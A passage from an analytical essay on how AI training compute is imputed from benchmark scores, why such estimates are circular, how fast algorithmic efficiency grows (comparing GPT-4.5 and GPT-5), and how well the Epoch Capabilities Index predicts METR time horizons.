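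The slope of accuracy against compute shows how small a gain is enough to cause a large error. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then improves its post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model's answers with examples and feedback. If this adds 6 points on GPQA Diamond and almost no compute, the imputed compute rises by a factor of

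10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2

and the model appears to have used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Denain found a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase, though with much more scatter. There the same 6 points would multiply the estimate by about 2.3.

Differences in how people run a test have the same effect. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the difference to evaluation settings. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, those 10 points correspond to a factor of 6.8. Taking the median over many benchmarks helps with errors like this one if they affect only some of the scores, but it doesn't correct for better training that has raised all of them.

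Imputing training compute from benchmark scores can also underestimate it. Developers often train a small model on more data than is optimal for its compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model scores lower than expected for its compute.

Cross-validation can't reveal an efficiency advantage that only the undisclosed models have. The models held out in the table came from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whereas the main targets came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the target models were trained twice as efficiently as the reference models, estimates of their training compute would tend to be twice the true values, and the cross-validated error would still be 2.2.

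For these reasons, an imputed figure is better understood as a capability estimate expressed in units of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes each model by the compute that a model in the Llama 2 family would need to match it, and labels the scale "Llama-2 FLOPs". GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ would be less misleading with a similar label, because it is an estimate of the compute the reference developers would have needed to match GPT-4o.

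### Circular agreement

Suppose models A and B each used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but B scores 56% on GPQA Diamond and A scores 50%, because B had better post-training. If A lies on the fitted line and both developers keep their compute secret, imputing compute from the scores gives 2 × 10²⁵ for A and 6.3 × 10²⁵ for B. An analyst who then compares the imputed compute with the scores will find that B has 3.2 times as much compute and scores 6 points higher, as the slope predicts. The comparison had to match the slope because the slope was used to calculate the compute figures.

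The estimates have a close to 100% chance of agreeing even if the efficiency assumption is false. By the same calculation as in the Perrin case, their agreement therefore barely changes the probability that the assumption is true.

Comparing imputed compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index has nearly the same problem. The framework Ho and colleagues built for the index uses no compute data, so analysts can compare the index with disclosed compute without circularity. But Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks that feed the index, including GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPQA is also used to impute compute. Even where the two sets of benchmarks differ, models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. If imputed compute and the index rank models with undisclosed compute in the same order, this mostly shows that benchmark scores are correlated.

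Adding inferred compute figures to a dataset makes the relationship between compute and benchmark scores look tighter than it is. Suppose 20 models with disclosed compute typically deviate by 6 points from the fitted curve, and that 10 more are added whose compute was inferred from their scores using that curve. The added models lie exactly on the curve, so the typical deviation falls to 4.9 points, although they provide no new information about compute. If compute were inferred from several benchmarks, the added points would not lie exactly on each curve, but they would still be too close.

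Epoch AI warns in its documentation that compute estimates based on benchmark scores "should be excluded from analyses of the relationship between benchmarks and compute", and it records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these estimates out. Estimates that combine scores with hardware evidence, such as the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are partly circular and need the same care.

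The circularity also matters for regulation. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, citing its link with benchmark performance. This is a reasonable argument for a compute threshold when developers report their compute. But a regulator who judges capability by compute inferred from benchmark scores is in effect applying a benchmark threshold, with error added by the conversion.

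Imputed figures have legitimate uses. Epoch AI imputed the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of how fast training compute was growing inside and outside China. The study did not relate compute to scores, so it was not circular. Imputation could still have biased it. If later models are more efficient, imputation overestimates their compute and makes growth look too fast. However, adding the 11 models did not noticeably change the results.

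### Comparisons that could fail

Comparing inferred compute with disclosed compute avoids this circularity. When Meta publishes a Llama model's parameter and token counts, its training compute can be calculated from them without using its GPQA score. Such comparisons have exposed the false assumption that models trained with equal compute are equally capable. Denain found that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better than older models trained with the same compute. Inferring their compute from a curve fitted to older models would have overestimated it and hidden the error.

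Another kind of test uses benchmarks that played no part in the imputation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks, fitting their curves to older models and testing them on newer ones. Training compute predicted the scores with a typical error of 10.2 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for release date and 6.8 for a single factor extracted from the models' scores on the other benchmarks.

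This suggests that a compute figure imputed from some benchmarks should predict scores on others fairly well, but accurate predictions would not show that the figure is right. Model B, for example, appears to have used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its post-training helped only with science questions, that figure will overpredict its score on a held-out coding benchmark, which will expose the problem. If the post-training helped equally with everything, the prediction will be correct even though the compute figure is 3.2 times too high. Held-out benchmarks can test whether a capability gain is general, but not whether it came from efficiency or compute.

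Two studies from 2026 try to avoid the efficiency problem by using scores that better training should not improve much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, and earlier research estimated that models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li fitted the relation between score and parameter count on 93 models of known size. In leave-one-out tests, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended about a factor of 3 in either direction.

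Li also tested the efficiency assumption. Among 100 dated models, accuracy at a given model size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been 1.29 points a month if factual recall had become more efficient as quickly as published estimates suggest for other abilities. The result supports using factual recall to compare models of different ages, although accuracy may understate recall in models trained to refuse uncertain questions. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly uses memorized passages to obtain lower bounds on model size.

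Neither method gives training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, compute depends on active parameters, whereas Li found that factual recall tracks total parameters. These size estimates also would not be entirely independent of the Epoch index, because it includes SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of factual questions.

Hardware evidence bears more directly on compute, but its inputs may also overlap. For GPT-4, tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* multiplies a reported 280 billion active parameters by 13 trillion tokens and by 6, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reported 25,000 A100 chips running for three months at 33% utilization give about the same total. The match is impressive if the reports were independent. If both sets of numbers came from a single leak, or if someone worked out the utilization from the other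 figures, the match shows only that the numbers are consistent.

No developer appears to have disclosed a model's compute after Epoch AI had imputed it. The closest case to an external test is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among models whose compute was imputed, and doesn't explain the figure separately. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated the hardware from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third-party estimate. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and that training took 90 to 165 days. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the low figures with 30% utilization give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high figures with 50% give 7 × 10²⁶.

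The imputed figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below this whole range, by a factor of 1.5 at the low end and 11 at the high end. If the true figure were 2.6 × 10²⁶, near the middle of the range, the imputed figure would be too low by a factor of 4, which is a large error but within the interval from cross-validation. The hardware estimate may also be wrong. At 40% utilization, about 20,600 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days, so the imputed figure could be right if OpenAI used only half of the smallest cluster that Epoch AI considered likely.

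If the hardware estimate is roughly right, greater efficiency can't explain the error, because it would have made the imputed figure too high. Extrapolation is a likelier cause. The largest model in the cross-validation table used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so those tests did not cover models several times larger. The choice of reference models also matters in that range. Tmychow fitted scores to compute for the Llama 3 family alone and assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On that assumption, GPT-4.5 scored on or above the Llama trend. Using the Llama curve to infer GPT-4.5's compute from its scores would therefore give at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about four times the figure on Epoch AI's list.

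## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the estimates of algorithmic efficiency

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, yet Ho and colleagues give it a higher capability score than GPT-4.5 (2.65 against 2.09). Ranking the two models by training compute would give the opposite order. Either one of these estimates is wrong, or OpenAI had found ways to get more capability from each operation. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

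### The evidence on compute

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence gives a range of 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many people estimate that the model used about ten times GPT-4's compute. According to *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, no released numbers support that figure, but five times the parameters and twice the data would produce it. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the hardware range.

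For GPT-5, Epoch AI argues mainly from what OpenAI had the means and time to do. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at a far lower cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time, when Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding.

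This argument is plausible but indirect, and it depends on which compute figure for GPT-4.5 one accepts. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's compute at around a fifth of that of Grok 4, which xAI released a month earlier. Epoch AI lists the previous model, Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4 used at least as much, GPT-5 used at least 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is at the very bottom of the hardware range for GPT-4.5, but above the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for it. If the listed figure is right, GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5, not less.

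The judgement also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. And if a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

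### From a capability gap to a compute ratio

Ho and colleagues relate the capability score to training compute with the equation

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The term b represents algorithmic quality, so a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

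The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data, so b should be the same for every model in a family. Three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The values of k were 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times more compute adds 0.39 to the score.

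The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56. If two models have the same b, the equation turns a capability gap into a ratio of compute:

F₂/F₁ = exp((C₂ − C₁)/k) = exp(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28

GPT-4.5 would therefore have needed about 28 times as much compute to match GPT-5 with the same training recipe. This makes GPT-5 about 28 times as efficient if the two models used equal compute, and about 56 times as efficient if GPT-5 used half as much.

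Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows 6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow only 2.2-fold in the 161 days between the two releases. The table repeats the calculation for each family, using the growth rate corresponding to that family's slope.

| Source of k | k | Compute ratio equal to the gap | Efficiency growth per year | Growth between the releases | Left unexplained |
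|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 22 | 5× | 2.0 | 11 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 | 4× | 1.8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 106 | 20× | 3.7 | 28 |
| Average | 0.168 | 28 | 6× | 2.2 | 13 |

The ratio is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of the exponent. But with any of the slopes, ordinary growth in efficiency leaves a factor of at least 9 unexplained, and more if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

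### What may fill the gap

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4.5 was already behind when it came out. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, was released earlier and scores 2.28, which is 0.19 higher. The rate of 6 times a year describes models that were the most capable yet when released, and GPT-4.5 wasn't one of them.

A comparison over a longer period shows how much this matters. GPT-4 scores 1.60. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it was only about 1.9 times as efficient, after nearly two years. If GPT-5 used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it was about 120 times as efficient as GPT-4 after 2.4 years, or about 7 times a year, close to the central estimate. (This doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because Ho and colleagues fitted it to frontier models like these.) On these assumptions, almost all of the gain since GPT-4 came between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, when efficiency rose by a factor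 of more than 60 in 161 days. Annualizing that gives an absurd rate of more than 10,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute, which annualizes to a gain of 5¹², or 244 million, times a year.

Reasoning training is the most likely source of the jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Multiplying that by the ordinary growth of 2.2 gives 22, which is close to 28. But this counts some progress twice, because the recent frontier models used for the estimate of 6 times a year are also reasoning models.

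The step from GPT-4o to o1 is a cleaner comparison than the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of GPT-4o's compute. On those assumptions, the two models used nearly the same training compute, but o1 scores 2.28 on the index and GPT-4o scores 1.77. With k at 0.168, that gap of 0.51 corresponds to about 21 times as much compute, twice the figure from the three benchmarks. A k of 0.22 would make the two figures match. Either the k estimated from the Llama models is too low for OpenAI's models, or the index and the three benchmarks measure somewhat different gains.

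Some of the gain comes from the extra computation that reasoning models do when they answer, rather than from training efficiency. F leaves out this computation, so its effect is counted in b. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports results at the high setting for reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Ho and colleagues' score is also for the high setting, and they take the best result when a model has several on a benchmark. For the early reasoning models, about half of the benefit seems to come from the training itself, since they beat their base models even with the reasoning switched off. If the same share held for GPT-5, a good part of the factor of 28 would reflect compute used to produce each answer.

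The slope comes only from Meta's models and could be wrong, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. To reduce the ratio from 28 to 2.2, k would have to be about 0.71, more than three times the highest family slope. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 suggests a much lower limit. If GPT-4.5 used ten times more compute than GPT-4 and was no less efficient, k cannot exceed 0.49/ln 10, or 0.21, and at that value the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 still equals about 14 times more compute. Tmychow's finding that GPT-4.5 performed on or above the Llama 3 trend also suggests that Meta's slopes aren't far too low for OpenAI's models, although it relies on the same unconfirmed factor of ten.

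### Why the gap refutes neither method

These explanations have something in common, which is that each of them would appear in the equation as a higher b. Ho and colleagues calculate b for each model by subtraction:

b = C − k log F

Some value of b makes the equation fit perfectly whatever the values of C and F, even if those values are misleading. If GPT-5's developers had tuned it to well-known benchmarks and raised its score by 0.12 without making it more able in general, it would look twice as efficient as it was. A model would look four times as efficient as it was if Epoch AI's compute figure for it were a quarter of the true value.

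The first example uses a realistic number. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 higher on benchmarks for which AI companies report their results than on benchmarks for which they don't. Random splits of the benchmarks often produce differences this large, so the result is not good evidence of tuning, but it also doesn't rule out enough tuning to double a model's apparent efficiency.

When compute and benchmark scores disagree about two models, an analyst can therefore always keep both measures by concluding that one model is more efficient. The equation is still testable, because it implies that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family, and that different families have similar slopes. The low slope for Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues could not explain, counts against the second implication. But a single pair of models from different recipes, such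 as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, cannot test the equation.

The gap could count against one of the methods only if someone measured efficiency separately. The usual way is to train two versions of a model, one with a new technique and one without, and find how much extra compute the second needs to match the first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such an experiment on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, reduced from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million. The experiment measures performance by the model's error in predicting text, so the result doesn't depend on benchmark scores.

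Suppose OpenAI ran such experiments at full scale and found that the changes between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were worth a factor of 10. If the two models had used equal training compute, the capability gap would still imply a factor of 28. The remaining factor of 2.8 would have to come from an error in a score, a compute figure or k, or from compute used when answering. OpenAI hasn't published such an experiment.

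### How fast efficiency grows

Without such experiments, researchers estimate efficiency from the record of released models. The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. It concluded that better algorithms had contributed less to progress over that period than growth in compute.

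The 2025 estimate of 6 times a year comes from the equation above. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50 across the three Llama families and their statistical margins. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the figure of 6 without this range.

Ho and colleagues also tried several other methods, and their results differ by more than a factor of 7.

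| Estimate | Basis | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | about 3× | |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Most capable models; k from three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest b at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models; k from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
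| Ho and colleagues | One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute used within a narrow band of capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute used to reach a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | |

The lowest of these results has a known bias. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so when all models go into a single fit, the slope attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. That raises k to 0.22 and lowers the apparent growth in efficiency. The regression has a related problem. Compute and release date rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them drove capability.

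The highest estimates are for "catch-up" progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, combines Epoch AI's compute figures with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each score on the index, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The median of these lines gives 16× per year, and a weighted average gives about 60×.

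Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Once one company has built a capable model, others know that it can be done, can copy some of the methods, and can train a smaller model on the larger one's answers (distillation). A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 is therefore compatible with a lower rate at the frontier.

In the comments on the post, one critic objected that the method was unreliable because the lines for individual scores gave results ranging from 2 times a year to about 30,000. He also suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training, which would make later models look like a huge improvement. The author reran the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic withdrew that objection, though he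 still thought the fall was significant given that only two models had been removed.

Other objections remained. Companies may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. The data also leave out models whose compute nobody can estimate well. The author granted that o1 had plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the later savings would look smaller. The critic's objections are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60, but they don't support the older figure of 3 times a year, which he agreed was too low for catch-up.

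### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that algorithmic efficiency improves at a single rate. But a technique that halves the compute needed for a small model may save much more on a large one, and then the rate depends on the size of the models compared. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient in total, equivalent to tripling every year for about nine years, and then tested individual innovations by experiment. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of those innovations gave small gains that were the same at every scale and together came to less than a factor of 10. Most of the total came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute.

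Suppose a technique saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It then saves a factor of 16 at 10²² FLOP and 128 at 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A developer who kept using this one technique in ever larger runs would appear to become about 1.6 times as efficient every year without inventing anything. Someone who measured efficiency at a fixed, small scale would find no improvement.

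In the equation, such a technique raises k as well as b. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assumed a constant k because they had too few models of very different sizes to test it. Their own slopes don't rise over time, although one might expect them to if newer techniques favoured large models. The newest family, Llama 3.1, has the lowest slope. This is weak evidence either way, because each family has only four models and all three share the same basic architecture. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho largely accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding, including its implications for his own earlier method.

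Gundlach and colleagues' work is the closest available to a separate measurement of efficiency, and it was informative because the results disagreed. The sum of the gains from individual innovations fell short of the supposed total by a factor of more than 2,000. Investigating that gap revealed that the totals relied on an unstated assumption that an innovation gives the same efficiency gain at every scale.

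### What "broadly consistent" is worth

Ho and colleagues say their estimates of efficiency growth are higher than earlier ones but "broadly consistent with prior work", and they cite this agreement as support for their capability scale. They argue that their simple approach produces rankings that match experts' impressions and a rate of algorithmic progress in line with the literature, which "gives us confidence that our modeling approach is useful".

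This argument has some merit, because the fit uses neither compute nor dates, so nothing in it guaranteed a plausible rate. A badly flawed scale might have implied that efficiency was falling, or growing a thousandfold every year. Ho and colleagues claim only that the approach is useful, and they also publish the results that fit less well.

But the test was easy to pass. The new estimate's range runs from a sixth of its central value to eight times it, so it would have included the old figure of 3 for any central value between 1 and 18. If a faulty scale could have produced any central value from 1 to 400 (the highest result in Ho and colleagues' own checks), with equal chances for equal ratios, it would have passed about 48% of the time. If a sound scale would pass 95% of the time, the calculation used in the Perrin case shows that agreement raises confidence in the scale from 0.60 to about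 0.75. If the test had required a central value within a factor of two of the old one, a faulty scale would have passed only 23% of the time, and passing would have raised confidence to 0.86. The estimate of 6 would only just have met that standard.

A twofold difference in the annual rate also matters more than it seems, because the rates compound. After five years, training is 243 times more efficient if efficiency triples every year, and 7,776 times more efficient if it grows sixfold.

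The agreement also doesn't test every assumption behind the scale. Doubling all the capability scores would double both k and the yearly rise in b, leaving the efficiency estimate unchanged. But a wrong link function could stretch some distances on the scale more than others, which would change the estimate. Frontier scores rise by about 0.55 a year. If the scale stretched the differences between recent frontier models by 30% but not those between the Llama models used for k, b would rise by an extra 0.165 a year, and an apparent growth rate of 6 would become about 16. This distortion is serious, but 16 is still within the published range of 1 to 50, so Ho and colleagues could have called it broadly consistent too.

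The two estimates also measure slightly different things. The earlier one covers pre-training up to 2023, whereas the later one includes post-training and the first reasoning models. Efficiency in this broader sense might well have grown faster, so a sound scale could have given 6, or even 15, when the old figure was 3, and exact agreement would not necessarily have been stronger evidence for the scale.

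The same problem affects an apparently tighter match. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, gives three estimates of how long efficiency takes to double: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Dario Amodei and 7½ months from another paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The first comes from the training compute of past models. The second comes from Amodei's guess that efficiency now grows about fourfold a year, and he may have known Epoch AI's figure when he made it. The third comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which a developer can cut by distilling a large model into a small one without making the large one any cheaper to train. The rates for training and for running could therefore differ widely, and their closeness here is little evidence that either is right.

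## Predicting METR's time horizon from the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both measure what finished models can do, so comparing them requires no guess about training compute or algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues looked for a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons because the scores have no natural unit. A three-hour task is easier to picture than GPT-5's score of 2.65. Forecasters have since used similar formulas to predict time horizons before METR measured them.

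The two estimates use different tests, but Nguyen and Fithian describe both as applications of item-response theory, which infers the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together from the results. Both methods assume that one number can represent ability and that success follows an S-shaped curve, so comparing them is a poor test of either assumption.

### The conversion formula

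Ho and colleagues took the models for which Kwa and colleagues had published time horizons and chose about 60% of them at random. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the horizon to the capability score, C, and tested it on the remaining 40%. In minutes, the result is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The predicted horizon doubles whenever C rises by about 0.19. GPT-4's C of 1.60 gives a predicted horizon of exp(1.32), or about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's C of 2.65 gives exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes.

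How close these predictions are depends on the version of METR's task suite. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to horizons from the original suite of 170 tasks, TH1. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1.

| Model | C | Predicted (min) | TH1 (min) | TH1.1 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
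| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The prediction for GPT-5 is 31% above the TH1 figure and 15% below the TH1.1 figure. METR's own estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between the two versions, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs. METR's intervals are also wide. The TH1 interval for GPT-5 runs from 68 to 281 minutes. Six of the seven predictions fall inside METR's TH1 intervals, and the one for Claude Opus 4 falls just outside.

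On the models held back for testing, the formula achieved an R² of 0.85, meaning it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors for individual models can still be large. If the tested models' horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of 4, an R² of 0.85 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.7. The test was also small, with only about ten of roughly 26 models, judging from the numbers Ho and colleagues give.

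The index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues caution that so few points can easily produce a high correlation. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative R² values, so their predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon.

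The fit could not have revealed an error that makes all of METR's horizons too long or too short by the same factor. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that horizons double about every five months. But it puts GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's TH1.1 figure. If all of METR's horizons had been four times as long, Ho and colleagues would have obtained exp(3.69C − 3.19), which differs from their actual formula only in the constant, and the R² would have been the same.

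The formula also cannot independently support METR's rate of growth. Ho and colleagues use it to convert the yearly rise of 0.55 in frontier scores into horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. This result depends on the factor of 3.69, which they obtained by fitting METR's horizons.

### How much the calendar explains

Newer models tend to have both higher index scores and longer horizons, and this common trend can produce a high correlation by itself. The seven models in the table show how high. Release date accounts for 86% of the variation in their index scores and 92% of the variation in the logarithm of their TH1 horizons. If the two measures had nothing in common except their rise over time, the R² between them would be the product of these figures:

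0.86 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79

The actual R² between the index and the seven models' horizons is 0.95, only slightly higher than the 0.92 for release date. Among the five models from 2025, release date predicts horizons better, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.81 for the index.

The index may still add information beyond release date. The seven models' deviations from the trend on the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are below the trend on both measures, and o3 and GPT-5 are above it on both. Seven models are too few to establish how strong this relationship is. METR also concentrates on notable new releases, for which release date is an unusually good predictor. Pimpale and colleagues studied a wider range of models and found that a general factor extracted from benchmark scores predicted other scores with about half the error of release date.

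Choosing the test models at random made the formula's test easier. A random split puts models from every period in both groups, so the formula is mostly tested on models that fall between ones it was fitted to. Fitting it to models released before a certain date and testing it on later ones would have been closer to real forecasting.

The range of models also affects R². In the earlier example, horizons varied by a factor of 4 and the typical error was a factor of 1.7. If the horizons varied by only a factor of 2, as they might among models released within a few months of each other, the same error would give an R² of 0.40. A high R² across many years is therefore weak evidence that the formula can separate the latest models.

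Epoch AI gives a similar warning about correlations between benchmarks. It calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models tested on both. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI presents this broad agreement as the reason for building a single index, but cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. It gives METR's horizons as an example. They run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

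Some of the correlations are also based on very few models, since Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

### Models released close together

Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other removes most of the trend. The table below gives the ratio of two models' horizons, first as the formula predicts it and then as METR measured it on TH1.

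| Pair | Time between releases | Predicted ratio | METR's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4 | 5 weeks | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 to Grok 4 | 4 weeks | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The prediction for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, is approximate because it uses scores converted from the index's current scale to an older one. On the current scale, Epoch AI gives o3 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on that scale correspond to 0.84 on the older one, so a gap of 2.4 points corresponds to about 0.10, or a factor of 1.5 in the horizon.

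In all three pairs, the model with the higher index score also has the longer horizon. This includes o3 and Claude Opus 4, whose release dates alone would suggest the opposite order, so the index contains some information about horizons that release dates do not. It is much less reliable about the size of the gaps. It puts o3 far ahead of Claude Opus 4, although METR found their horizons nearly equal.

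This error probably arises because most of METR's tasks involve software, and Claude models are better at coding than their overall scores suggest, as their SWE-bench Verified results showed. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One resembles general capability, and Burnham calls the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. An index that averages all these skills will tend to underestimate Claude's software horizon.

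Gemini 2.5 Pro deviates in the other direction. A commenter on *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion, noted that the model did much better than o3 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but worse on SWE-bench and METR's tasks. Its mathematical strength could raise its index score without lengthening its time horizon.

These deviations are more informative than the R² of 0.85. If METR's horizon were only a noisy measure of general capability, we would not expect models with unusually long horizons to also do unusually well on a separate coding benchmark. The pattern supports METR's claim to measure software ability in particular and counts against treating the index as a measure of every skill equally. The evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of models.

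### Campbell and Fiske's test

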